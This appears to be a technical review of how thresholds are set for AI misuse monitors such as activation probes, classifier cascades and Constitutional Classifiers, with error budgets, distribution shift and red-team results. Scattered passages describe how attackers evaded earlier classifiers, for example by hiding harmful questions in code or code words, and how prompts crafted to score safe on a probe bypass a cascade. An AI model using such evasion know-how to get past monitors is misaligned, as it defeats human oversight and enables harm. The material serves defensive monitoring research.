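1. They chose a reference threshold for requests and another for assistance, so that the probe flagged the same share of harmless chunks of each type (1% or 5%).
2. They then moved both thresholds by the same amount until the probe flagged at most 1% or 5% of harmless sessions.

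Let *s* be the highest token score in a chunk and *b* the reference threshold for that type of chunk. The session's score is the largest value of *s* − *b* over its chunks, and the system flags the session if that score is at least the shared offset. Step 1 is needed because many pairs of thresholds would satisfy the same cap on sessions. The researchers did not test other ways of choosing the pair.

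The test set has 6,282 sessions, of which 2,828 contain at least one harmful chunk. At the 5% setting, the probe's results depend heavily on the unit used to count errors.

| What the researchers counted | Result at the 5% setting |
|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% |
| Harmful sessions with any alarm | 94.1% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.44% |
| Harmless chunks flagged, all sessions | 10.83% |
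| Harmless chunks flagged, harmless sessions only | 0.80% |
| Harmless chunks flagged, harmful sessions only | 21.0% |

The chunk FPR of 10.83% is twice the session FPR. This can happen even if one flagged chunk is enough to flag a session, because almost all the flagged harmless chunks are in sessions that also contain harmful ones. An alarm on one of these chunks is wrong about where the harm is, but it doesn't interrupt an innocent user. Some of these alarms may be correct, since the researchers reviewed them and found that many of the chunks appeared harmful despite their labels.

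These rates also show how much false alarms cluster within sessions. They imply that a harmless session has about 13 chunks. If alarms were independent at 0.80% per chunk and sessions were equally long, about 10% of harmless sessions would be flagged. The actual figure is 5.44%, so a flagged harmless session has two flagged chunks on average.

The choice of unit can also change which monitor looks better. Kimi K3, an open language model that the researchers instructed to score each chunk, detected only 72.7% of harmful chunks at the same setting, but it flagged 92.6% of harmful sessions, almost as many as the probe. The two are nearly equally accurate for an operator who only needs to know which sessions to review, but the probe is much better for one who wants to stop a harmful action and let the rest of the session continue.

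Lowering the false-alarm budget from 5% to 1% of harmless sessions reduces detection from 94.1% to 80.2% of harmful sessions, and from 93.1% to 65.0% of harmful chunks. Harmful sessions contain nearly nine harmful chunks on average. If the probe had an independent 65% chance of detecting each chunk, it would flag almost every harmful session. At the 1% budget it misses a fifth of them, so its misses are concentrated in certain sessions, where more text barely raises the chance of detection.

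A probe may also flag a harmful session too late. Of the 2,828 harmful sessions, the first alarm came before the first harmful chunk in 279, during it in 1,586 and after it in 795. The other 168 had no alarm. The probe had therefore raised an alarm by the end of the first harmful chunk in 66% of harmful sessions, compared with the 94.1% it flagged at some point.

Training labels should match the unit that matters. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained otherwise identical probes on chunk labels and on one label per session. They scored both by the area under the ROC curve below a 10% FPR, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5. At one typical training setting, probes trained on chunk labels scored 0.900 at finding harmful requests and 0.863 at finding harmful assistance, while those trained on session labels scored 0.641 and 0.614. Session labels were slightly better for telling harmful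 sessions from harmless ones, at 0.958 versus 0.947.

For this design, raw scores did better on validation data than scores averaged over four tokens. The probe's memory of earlier tokens may already have much of the same effect as averaging.

### The same probe on outside data

Thresholds set to meet a false-positive budget on validation sessions gave different false-positive rates on other traffic. On 3,217 harmless sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding work with agents, the probe flagged 0.56% at the 5% setting and 0.09% at the 1% setting. These rates were lower because the validation sessions were deliberately more challenging than ordinary programming. On 750 harmless cybersecurity questions from Meta's CyberSecEval benchmark, the probe flagged 5.73% at the 5% setting and 2.00% at the 1% setting, twice the nominal budget. It caught 78.7% of 1,000 harmful requests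 at the 5% setting and 67.6% at the 1% setting.

False-positive rates also varied within the main test set. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 2.5% of harmless sessions from the researchers' synthetic data and 6.9% of those from deployment. In a small set from the security company Gray Swan, it flagged 19%, with a standard error of almost 9 percentage points.

SWE-chat sessions run to about a million tokens, so they are a good test of whether false alarms build up with length. Beyond 128,000 tokens, the probe flagged fewer harmless sessions than two simpler probes did. Language models that read each session as a whole flagged fewer still, but they make only one judgement per session, or a few for very long ones, whereas a probe makes one per token. The evidence on length is limited because a false positive rate of 0.56% is only about 18 sessions, which the researchers divided among six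 length groups. The longest group has only 339 sessions, so one more false alarm there would raise its rate by 0.3 percentage points. If errors were independent across tokens, as in the table above, nearly every million-token session would have a false alarm. The probe clearly doesn't behave that way, but there is too little data to tell how steeply its FPR rises with length.

The researchers also replayed attacks by Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had tried to make Beam carry out 88 harmful behaviours. Of 15,507 attempts, 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 1,171 of the successful attempts before Beam's answer began and 24 more during the answer. That left 87 successes without an alarm, or 0.56% of all attempts. If only alarms before the answer are counted, the rate is 0.72%.

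The result is less reassuring when counted by behaviour. Shade had succeeded at least once on 77 of the 88 behaviours before monitoring, and on 16 it still had at least one success that the probe did not flag. For an attacker who needs only one answer, that count matters more than the 0.56%. If the 87 misses had been spread at random over equal numbers of successes for each behaviour, however, about 53 behaviours would have had at least one miss. The misses therefore seem to be concentrated in a few behaviours, which more training data might fix. Shade also had no feedback from the probe, so these figures don't show how well the probe would resist an attacker who could see which attempts it blocked.

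### What turns a score into an alarm

Gao argues that errors should be counted over the unit in which alarms burden the operator. In the study's test of planted instructions, that unit is a case, meaning one task that an agent attempts ten times. A false alarm on any safe attempt counts against the whole case. This method suits a system that retries failed tasks, but it does not give the error rate of a system that runs each task once.

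The number of attempts makes a large difference. Gao recalculated the threshold for one, three, five and ten attempts, keeping the 5% cap each time. The table shows the results for a monitor that used the visible text and forecasts from a second language model, but not activations.

| Attempts per case | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 36% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 19% |
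| 5 | 1.5% | 9% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 5% |

With more attempts, the highest harmless score in a case tends to rise, so the threshold has to rise too. Harmful attempts also get more chances to cross the threshold, but in this test the extra chances did not make up for the stricter threshold. The samples are very small (5 detections in 14 cases in the top row and 2 in 38 in the bottom row), and a different set of cases counts as harmful in each row. The table therefore gives a reason not to reuse a threshold under a different retry policy, but it can't reliably show how fast detection falls. A system that stops at the first alarm would need its own test, because stopping prevents the later attempts.

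An average over cases can also hide where the alarms occur. At the 5% cap, this monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14% of those involving the messaging program Slack. Both of its false alarms and all of its correct detections were in Slack cases.

Gao grades the evidence for a monitor at three levels. The lowest level requires a probe to predict the outcome from activations. The middle level requires activations to improve on a good monitor that uses only the same text. The highest requires a threshold fixed in advance to keep false alarms under the cap on new data and catch enough harmful cases. None of the four monitors reached the highest level. Two reached the middle level. At a 5% cap, adding activations to a text monitor raised detection by 26 points for high-stakes inputs and by 11 points for predicting refusals. The two agent monitors reached only the lowest level.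 Activations can therefore be useful at a low FPR even when the alarm as a whole is not ready for use.

Training a probe on the same unit used to count errors may help. In one exploratory test, Gao trained the refusal monitor on the highest score per request, counting only the part of the ROC curve below a 10% FPR. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% cap detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A version for the 5% cap reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao tried both versions after seeing the test results, so they do not establish a better training method.

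### When two checks must both fire

Many systems use a cascade, in which a probe screens everything and a costlier classifier examines what the probe flags. Suppose the system blocks an exchange only if both checks flag it. Let F₁ and F₂ be their FPRs when each runs alone on all harmless traffic. The combined FPR is

F = F₁ × (the share of the first check's false alarms that the second check repeats).

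If the errors are independent, that share is F₂, and the two rates multiply. For example, FPRs of 5% and 1% give a combined FPR of 0.05%. If the second check repeats the first one's mistakes, F can be as high as the smaller of the two rates, which is 1% here.

Two successive checks tend to make the same mistakes because hard negatives are difficult for both to classify. In the invented example below, the two checks err independently within each type of traffic.

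| Harmless traffic | Share | First check flags | Second check flags | Both flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard negatives | 2% | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Ordinary | 98% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.007% |
| All | 100% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.65% |

The combined FPR is 0.65%, about 13 times the product of the individual checks' FPRs, and 99% of the false alarms come from hard negatives. A cascade can almost eliminate false alarms for ordinary users while still blocking a third of the requests from security professionals.

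Misses combine differently. If the first check misses a share M₁ of harmful exchanges, and the second misses a share *m* of those it receives, the total miss rate is

M₁ + (1 − M₁) × *m*.

This formula applies to traffic that no monitor reads, because an exchange that the first check clears never reaches the second. If M₁ is 20%, the cascade misses at least 20%, however good the second check is.

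The first check therefore needs a strict budget for misses and can have a loose one for false alarms. Suppose a million exchanges contain 100 harmful ones, and the second check catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives. A first check that flags 1% of harmless traffic and 80% of harmful traffic leads to about 10,000 second checks and 76 detections. Loosening it to flag 10% and 98% leads to about 100,000 second checks and 93 detections. Each additional detection takes around 5,300 more second checks, which is worthwhile if one miss does more harm than that much compute and delay. The combined FPR can never exceed F₂, whether or not the two checks' errors are independent, so an operator can limit the number of users wrongly blocked by capping F₂ alone.

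When any one of several monitors can block traffic, misses become rarer, but false alarms can add up. For example, six monitors that each flag a different 0.1% of harmless traffic block 0.6% of it in total.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested cascades in which the second check was a classifier as large as the guarded model. Putting a probe in front cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. The cascade sometimes did slightly better than the large classifier alone, which they think is because the two made different mistakes, so a lenient first check removed more of the large classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections. They also warn that the result may not hold against attackers, because a prompt crafted to get a confidently safe score from the probe never reaches the large classifier.

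### Constitutional Classifiers++

The system of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues shows how these budgets work at scale. It was the last of four that they compared, all aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

- **Last generation:** one classifier reads the prompt and another reads the reply separately.
- **Exchange classifier:** a single classifier reads the reply together with the prompt.
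- **Two-stage cascade:** a small exchange classifier screens all traffic for a larger one.
- **Production system:** a linear probe screens all traffic for a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5.

Classifying whole exchanges instead of separate texts also changes the unit for counting errors. Attackers had got past the previous-generation system by scattering a harmful question through computer code or by having the model answer in code words. The prompt and reply could each look harmless alone, but together they often revealed the attack.

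The researchers limited refusals on WildChat to 0.1%. They applied this limit to each of the first two systems as a whole, but only to the second classifier in the two-stage cascade. They then paid people to find jailbreaks. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions and a scoring guide rated each of those answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

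| System | Compute, relative to last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

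The saving in compute is the most certain of these results, and it follows from simple arithmetic. The average compute per exchange is the first check's compute plus the second check's compute multiplied by the share of exchanges escalated. In the two-stage cascade, the small classifier needed about a third as much compute as the large one, which ran on about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the large classifier's compute. A probe needs almost no compute, and it escalated about 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055. This is the eightfold reduction the researchers report. Most of it comes from the first check needing almost no compute, since the escalated share fell by only about half.

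With 0.05% of traffic flagged in the end, fewer than one escalated exchange in a hundred led to a flag. During that month-long trial, in December 2025, the system ran in the background without affecting users. The final decision was not a pure "both must fire" rule. For escalated exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the cutoff were 0, an exchange with a probe score of 4 and a classifier score of −3 would get 0.85 and be blocked, even though the classifier alone would have allowed it. The combination works well because the errors of the probe and the classifier are more independent than those of two text classifiers. In tests on recorded attacks, pairing the probe with the Haiku-based classifier let through fewer attacks than pairing that classifier with a smaller one. The classifier still checks only the exchanges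 that the probe escalates, so it cannot catch attacks that the probe misses.

Comparison with the first published system, which refused 0.38% of production traffic, probably overstates the improvement. The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% is almost eightfold, but the researchers' own version of the last-generation design refused only 0.073%, so the later designs account for a much smaller reduction. The production system also refused slightly more than the two systems before it. These rates come from different models and periods, so small differences between them mean little.

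The evidence on robustness is encouraging but weaker than the table suggests. If the production system were no better than the last generation, 198,000 attempts would still turn up one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time. We can't rank the three newer systems from these numbers. In the production system's favour, attackers spent about 1,700 hours on it with sample questions and scoring guides, and nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. Nobody in the paid programme found such a jailbreak for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

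The 0.05% figure is a share of queries, and it would be different if counted per user. If refusals were spread evenly, a person who sends 200 queries a month would have about a 10% chance of at least one refusal that month. In practice, refusals probably fall mostly on people who work in chemistry and biology.

### The Gemini two-threshold rule

In the cascades above, the probe can clear an exchange but can't block one by itself. Kramár and colleagues let it do both. As in classification with indecisions, the system clears scores at or below a lower threshold and flags those at or above an upper one, but here a language model decides the rest. The two error rates are then

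FPR = harmless share above the upper threshold + harmless share in between that the language model flags,

miss rate = harmful share below the lower threshold + harmful share in between that the language model clears.

The upper threshold saves compute on obvious attacks, but any false alarm by the probe above it blocks a user without a second check. The cap that F₂ puts on a pure cascade no longer applies, so the operator needs a strict false-alarm budget at the upper threshold and a strict miss budget at the lower one.

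To find good pairs of thresholds, the researchers start by sending every exchange to the language model. They then hand exchanges to the probe from both ends of the score range, letting it clear the lowest-scoring ones and flag the highest. At each step they choose the end that adds less error per language-model call avoided, weighting the two errors as in the rest of their study. Error can fall at first because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

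With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second check, deferring about 8% of cases gave the lowest weighted error, although an appendix to the paper gives about 3% for what seems to be the same setting. This error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone, and deferring more cases raised it. However, the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The researchers also chose the best deferral rate by comparing results on the test data, which probably makes its error look slightly lower than it is. The evidence for the large reduction in compute is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

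Choosing at random between pairs of thresholds could give deferral and error rates between those of the fixed pairs. Suppose one pair defers 2% of cases with an error of 3%, and another defers 8% with an error of 2%. A system that picks either pair with equal probability for each exchange would defer 5% on average, with an error of 2.5%. This can help an operator who has compute to defer exactly 5%, but not one who wants the lowest error, because the mixture's error is never lower than that of the better pair.

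Kramár and colleagues avoid randomisation for that reason, because fixed rules are easier to build and debug, and because an attacker can resend a request until it gets through by chance. Flagging tied scores at random has the same security weakness. If a randomised system uses the more lenient pair 10% of the time, and only that pair would let a certain attack through, the probability that at least one of 20 identical attempts succeeds is 88%. Under the stricter pair alone, all 20 would fail, and the attacker would have to change the request.

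## Whether a budget set on test data holds in use

An operator who sets a threshold with the umbrella algorithm can be 95% sure of staying under the cap only if new traffic comes from the same distribution as the held-out sample and the labels on that sample are correct. Deployed monitors rarely meet either assumption fully, because users change what they ask for, developers replace the language model, and annotators disagree about which requests are harmful.

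A small change in traffic can break a tight cap. If a share *q* of harmless traffic is of a kind that the held-out sample lacked, the overall FPR is

(1 − *q*) × F_old + *q* × F_new,

where F_old and F_new are the FPRs on familiar and new traffic. With F_old at 1%, *q* at 2% and F_new at 70%, the total is about 2.4%, more than twice a 1% cap. An FPR of 70% sounds extreme, but recent tests on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones have found rates that high.

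### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

The most direct test is in *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026), which covers five open language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Other developers had modified two of the models so that they rarely refuse. For each model, Schwarz averaged the activations for 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public list of openly harmful instructions, and for 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The difference between the two averages served as a linear probe. Schwarz set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the scores of another 100 AdvBench requests, so the probe should catch about 95% of harmful requests.

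On broad test data, the probes at these thresholds caught 94% to 98% of 320 further AdvBench requests and flagged at most 3 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which are written to sound dangerous. Every AUROC was at least 0.996.

Schwarz then applied the same probes and thresholds, unchanged, to 70 matched pairs of requests. The requests in each pair are similar in topic and form, but one is harmful and the other is legitimate. For example, a request to analyse a malicious program during an authorised investigation uses much the same vocabulary as a request to adapt that program for an attack. A language model drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand. In the table, the balanced error is the average of the miss rate and the FPR, so guessing gives 50%.

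| Model | Harmful requests caught, of 70 | Harmless requests blocked, of 70 | Balanced error, unchanged threshold | Balanced error, refitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 69 | 49% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 69 | 69 | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 | 57 | 44% | 23% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70 | 68 | 49% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 | 48 | 37% | 23% |

The probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests and blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. An operator who checked only the miss rate would have been satisfied, although some probes did no better than blocking every request.

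For the last column, Schwarz chose new thresholds on four fifths of the pairs, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. The errors fell but stayed between 23% and 33%, because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. AUROC on the pairs was only 0.70 to 0.86. Within a pair, however, the harmful request scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. This is probably because the score depends on both the topic and what the user wants done, so a harmless request on one topic can outscore a harmful request on another. A deployed monitor sees one request at a time and needs a single threshold for all topics.

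Other kinds of probe trained on the same broad data failed in the opposite direction. Schwarz tried logistic regression, a support vector machine with a curved boundary and a small neural network. They blocked 0% to 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. On Llama, logistic regression caught 37 harmful requests and blocked 5 harmless ones. Both groups of probes had nearly perfect AUROCs on the broad data and got their thresholds from the same rule, so an operator could not have predicted from those results which error would grow. With refitted thresholds, logistic regression had balanced errors of 16% to 30%.

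Probes trained on matched labels did separate the two kinds of request. On the three models tested this way, probes trained on some of the pairs had balanced errors of 4% to 11% on the others. Probes trained on the 70 pairs also ranked two further sets, of 120 and 217 pairs, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98. The activations therefore contain information that separates the requests, and the probes trained on broad data did not use it. The comparison is imperfect because the matched probes also read different layers and token positions. A classifier using only word counts also reached an AUROC of 0.955 after matched training, and adding activations to such text features gave no measurable improvement. Part of the probes' success may therefore come from remaining differences in wording within the pairs.

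The pairs are synthetic, and no second person checked the labels. A language model that labelled the requests independently gave the same label 94% of the time, and removing the pairs where it differed changed no FPR by more than four percentage points. However, it rated the two requests in a pair as similar in form only 72% of the time. Only three of the five probes met all the criteria Schwarz had set in advance for an "entanglement wall". The study gives strong evidence that a probe can do well on a broad test and still make severe errors on close look-alikes, but it does not show how common such requests are in real traffic.

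### A misplaced threshold or overlapping scores

Two failures can produce a high FPR on new traffic. In one, the probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, but all the scores have shifted, so the threshold is in the wrong place. In the other, the scores of the two classes overlap, so no threshold can separate them.

Suppose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless test data and 4 for harmful test data. The operator sets the threshold for a 1% FPR. The table shows what happens if all scores rise by 1.5, and if harmless scores rise by 2.5 while harmful scores stay the same.

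| Traffic | FPR, old threshold | Detection, old threshold | FPR, new threshold | Detection, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the test data | 1% | 95% | 1% | 95% |
| All scores 1.5 higher | 20% | 99.9% | 1% | 95% |
| Harmless scores 2.5 higher | 57% | 95% | 1% | 20% |

Resetting the threshold completely repairs the monitor in the second row but makes the one in the third nearly useless. The third row's AUROC of 0.86 and lowest possible balanced error of 23% are almost the same as Schwarz's results for Qwen 2.5 32B. An operator can reset the threshold with only harmless examples, but because the FPR returns to 1% in both cases, the operator also needs harmful examples to tell which of the two monitors is running.

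Schwarz's probes had both problems. Refitting the threshold for Llama lowered the balanced error from 49% to 33%, so the misplaced threshold accounted for 16 points. Most of the remaining 33% came from overlap.

### Moving a probe to a new model or dataset

Developers replace language models often and would prefer not to retrain a probe each time. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models using XSTest, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled reasoning model, which here means one trained further on text written by a stronger model.

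The transferred probes ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones about as well as before, even though the direction that separates the two classes had rotated by 17° to 35°. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench, which the probes had never seen. If the two classes formed round clouds of equal spread and only the direction changed, a probe would keep cos θ of the separation between them after a rotation of θ, which is 82% at 35°. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that the probe ignores.

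Thresholds did not transfer between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, which scored lower overall. At the default threshold, a 50% estimated probability of harm, the probes on the base models flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful at the same threshold. A developer who saw that AUROC had barely changed after a model update could easily miss this increase.

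Nobody had tuned the default threshold, so a better one would probably reduce these errors, but it could not eliminate them because the base-model probes had AUROCs of only 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench. A text-only classifier trained on the same XSTest prompts reached 0.64, so some of the probes did little better than that. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of the apparent errors may be labeling mistakes.

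### Look-alikes in prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that probes for such attacks can score well without detecting the injection. In the usual training data, harmless examples come from other moments of the same attacked sessions, so they differ from the attacks in position and length. A classifier with no access to the model or the text reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 using only seven numbers, such as the step number and the length of the last document.

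Kale and Vishwanath therefore tested probes on six open models with three kinds of harmless input. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A look-alike has the formatting of the attack but contains a harmless notice. A harmless instruction asks a person rather than the agent to do something innocent, such as bring a laptop to a workshop. They then added clean twins, look-alikes, other moments from clean sessions, and attacks without special formatting to the training data, and kept the same type of classifier. The table gives medians over the six models at the default threshold.

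| Applications | Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Usual | 59% | 95% | 81% |
| Seen in training | With matched examples | 17% | 11% | 33% |
| New | Usual | 39% | 81% | 58% |
| New | With matched examples | 6% | 10% | 15% |

As with Schwarz's pairs, better training examples fixed many of the errors that no threshold could fix. But the gain was partly specific to those examples, and the look-alikes in the training data all used one attack format. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other formats, the improved probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications and 21% in new ones. In new applications, at the default threshold, it also caught 58% of attacks without special formatting, while the same classifier trained on the usual data caught 89%.

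### Setting the threshold again on recent traffic

The simplest way to fix a misplaced threshold is to rerun the umbrella algorithm on recent harmless traffic. The new threshold keeps the FPR within the cap, with the chosen confidence, as long as traffic resembles the new sample. As before, a 1% cap needs at least 299 independent harmless examples.

Kale and Vishwanath trained a text classifier with the matched examples and moved it to new applications. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal documents in the training applications, it caught a median of 38% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. Resetting the threshold to flag 1% of normal documents in the new application raised that figure to 87% and required no attack examples.

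The same procedure lowered detection for their improved probe from 82% to 74%, because a fresh threshold controls false alarms but not detection. The threshold also needs to be reset whenever traffic changes. The Reflection AI probe's 5% setting flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions elsewhere, which shows that an outdated threshold can be too strict as well as too lenient.

### Separate budgets for groups

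A cap on the average FPR does not protect a small group, such as security workers. To protect each group, the operator can set a separate threshold from that group's own harmless traffic. Each group's FPR then stays under its cap with the chosen confidence. A 1% cap needs 299 harmless examples from each group.

This remedy requires identifying each user's group. Attackers would claim to be security workers if that gave them a more lenient threshold, so the operator has to verify membership, as trusted-access programmes do. Separate caps also don't reduce the overlap between harmless and harmful scores. If security workers' harmless requests score like those in the last row of the bell-curve table, a 1% cap for them leaves a detection rate of 20%. That rate may be acceptable for a vetted group with very few attackers.

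Another option is to limit the gap in error rates between groups. In *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023) cap the rate of one error across all users, then minimize a second error while limiting the gap between two groups' rates of it. They prove that the best rule applies a different likelihood-ratio cutoff to each group and does not depend on the overall prevalence of either class. They study lending, where the bank caps the share of defaulters it approves and limits the gap in how often it refuses reliable borrowers. A monitor could similarly cap misses and limit the gap in FPR between security workers and everyone else.

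Limiting the gap between two groups' FPRs can make one group worse off without helping the other. In one example from Fan and colleagues, translated into monitoring terms, misses are capped at 10% and the two groups have FPRs of 7.5% and 31.6%. Limiting the gap to 10 percentage points changes these to 21.2% and 31.2%, which nearly triples the first group's FPR and barely lowers the second's. The limit does not always do this much harm. In data on 30,000 credit-card holders in Taiwan, one of their two algorithms kept the gap between men and women within 5 points in about 95% of trials, and on average it did not refuse more reliable customers than a method without the limit. For a monitor, a separate cap on each group's FPR seems the better choice, since security workers want fewer interruptions for themselves, not more for others.

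### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives a weaker guarantee than the umbrella algorithm and needs less data. To cap false alarms at *a* with *n* held-out harmless examples, the operator chooses the lowest threshold for which

(false alarms in the sample + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *a*.

If the next harmless exchange comes from the same distribution as the *n* in the sample, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 scores. A threshold that allows *k* false alarms in the sample flags the next exchange only if its score ranks in the top *k* + 1, which has probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

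With 1,000 examples and a 1% cap, this allows nine false alarms in the sample, whereas the umbrella algorithm allows four. The resulting FPR is at most 1% when averaged over all the samples the operator might have collected, but the FPR of any particular threshold still has about a 46% chance of exceeding 1%. That may be good enough for an operator who resets the threshold every day, since high and low days average out, but it is a poor basis for a promise about one threshold that will be used for a year.

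The method can also cap an average loss that counts some errors more than others, as long as the loss has a maximum *B* and never rises as the threshold moves in the safer direction. The rule then becomes (total loss in the sample + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *a*. This suits misses, which vary widely in severity. But an operator might count the worst miss 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one and want the average loss per harmful exchange to be at most one ordinary miss. The operator would then need at least 999 harmful examples, even if the monitor caught them all.

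Online versions drop the assumption that traffic stays the same. They build on a method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021. In a simple form, the system adjusts the threshold after each harmless exchange:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (*e* − *a*).

Here *e* is 1 if the monitor flagged the exchange and 0 if not, and η sets the step size. With a 1% cap and η at 0.01, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0099 and each cleared exchange lowers it by 0.0001. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold cannot move far outside that range, so the rises and falls must nearly cancel. After *T* harmless exchanges, the share flagged therefore differs from *a* by at most (1 + η)/(η*T*), which is about 0.1 percentage points for 100,000 exchanges.

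This bound holds for any sequence of traffic, including one an attacker chooses, but it covers only the average over time. A monitor that blocks every harmless request on one day in a hundred and none on the other days meets a 1% cap. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the monitor detects harmful content, since even random scores would satisfy it. To apply the rule, the operator has to learn soon after each alarm whether it was false, which requires reviewers. Attackers can also poison the updates, as they can whenever an operator resets a threshold from live traffic. To control misses this way, the operator would have to find out about every miss, and operators rarely do.

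### When the labels are wrong

Wrong labels can disrupt a budget even if traffic never changes. Harmful exchanges mislabelled as harmless tend to score high, so the operator sets the threshold too high in order to clear them. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) shows that the ordinary umbrella algorithm then keeps the true FPR under the cap but leaves much of the budget unused. In one of its examples, the scores of harmless and harmful items follow bell curves with centres 2 standard deviations apart, and 15% of the items labelled harmless are really harmful. A threshold that flags 5% of the items labelled harmless has a true FPR of only 0.6%. It detects 30% of harmful items, compared with 64% at a true FPR of 5%.

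Yao and colleagues correct for this using the relation

true FPR = labelled FPR − (1 − *m*₀)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁) × (labelled detection rate − labelled FPR).

The operator measures the labelled rates with the faulty labels. *m*₀ is the share of truly harmless items among those labelled harmless, and *m*₁ is their share among those labelled harmful. In the example, *m*₀ is 85%, *m*₁ is 15% and the labelled detection rate is 25.7%, so the true FPR is 5% − (0.15/0.70) × 20.7%, or about 0.6%. The adjusted algorithm estimates how much the labelled FPR exceeds the true FPR at each possible threshold, subtracts that amount, and picks the lowest threshold that keeps the result within the cap.

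The correction keeps the true error under the cap with roughly the chosen confidence, and gets closer to that confidence as the sample grows. It needs labelled examples of both classes, and the operator must not overestimate how many labels are wrong. The table shows a simulation with 2,000 examples of each class, 5% of them mislabelled. The target was for the error to exceed a 10% cap in no more than 10% of runs.

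| Share of wrong labels the operator assumes | Runs that exceeded the cap | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary algorithm) | 0% | 73% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 77% |
| 5% (correct) | 8.7% | 80% |
| 7% | 46% | 83% |

Even an unbiased estimate of the noise isn't safe, because it is too high about half the time. The method also assumes that every item in a class is equally likely to be mislabeled. Annotators of monitor data probably make most of their mistakes on borderline requests, whose scores are near the threshold, so the correction could be wrong where the operator relies on it most.

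An operator who caps false alarms can often ignore wrong labels. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the operator treats all live traffic as harmless, harmful exchanges can use up at most a tenth of a 0.1% budget. Wrong labels matter more when the cap is on misses. Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples labelled harmful are really harmless and score like ordinary traffic. With a 1% cap, the umbrella algorithm allows only four misses in the sample, so the threshold must be low enough to flag at least six of those ten. That threshold will typically flag more than half of all harmless traffic.

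### How many harmful examples a cap on misses needs

With any of these methods, an operator can use harmless traffic it already has to limit false alarms, although the noise correction also needs some examples labelled harmful. Limiting misses requires many more harmful examples. The table gives the minimum number of harmful examples to hold out, assuming the monitor catches all of them. All rows except the one for conformal risk control use 95% confidence.

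| Method | 5% cap on misses | 0.1% cap on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella algorithm, including each reset | 59 | 2,995 |
| Separate cap for each group | 59 per group | 2,995 per group |
| Overall cap with a limit on the gap between two groups | 72 per group | 3,688 per group |
| Conformal risk control (average only) | 19 | 999 |
| Correction for wrong labels | 59, plus more to estimate the correction | 2,995, plus more to estimate the correction |

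If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 590,000 random exchanges to find 59 harmful ones, and about 30 million to find 2,995. Searching only among flagged exchanges takes far less work but makes the miss rate look too low.

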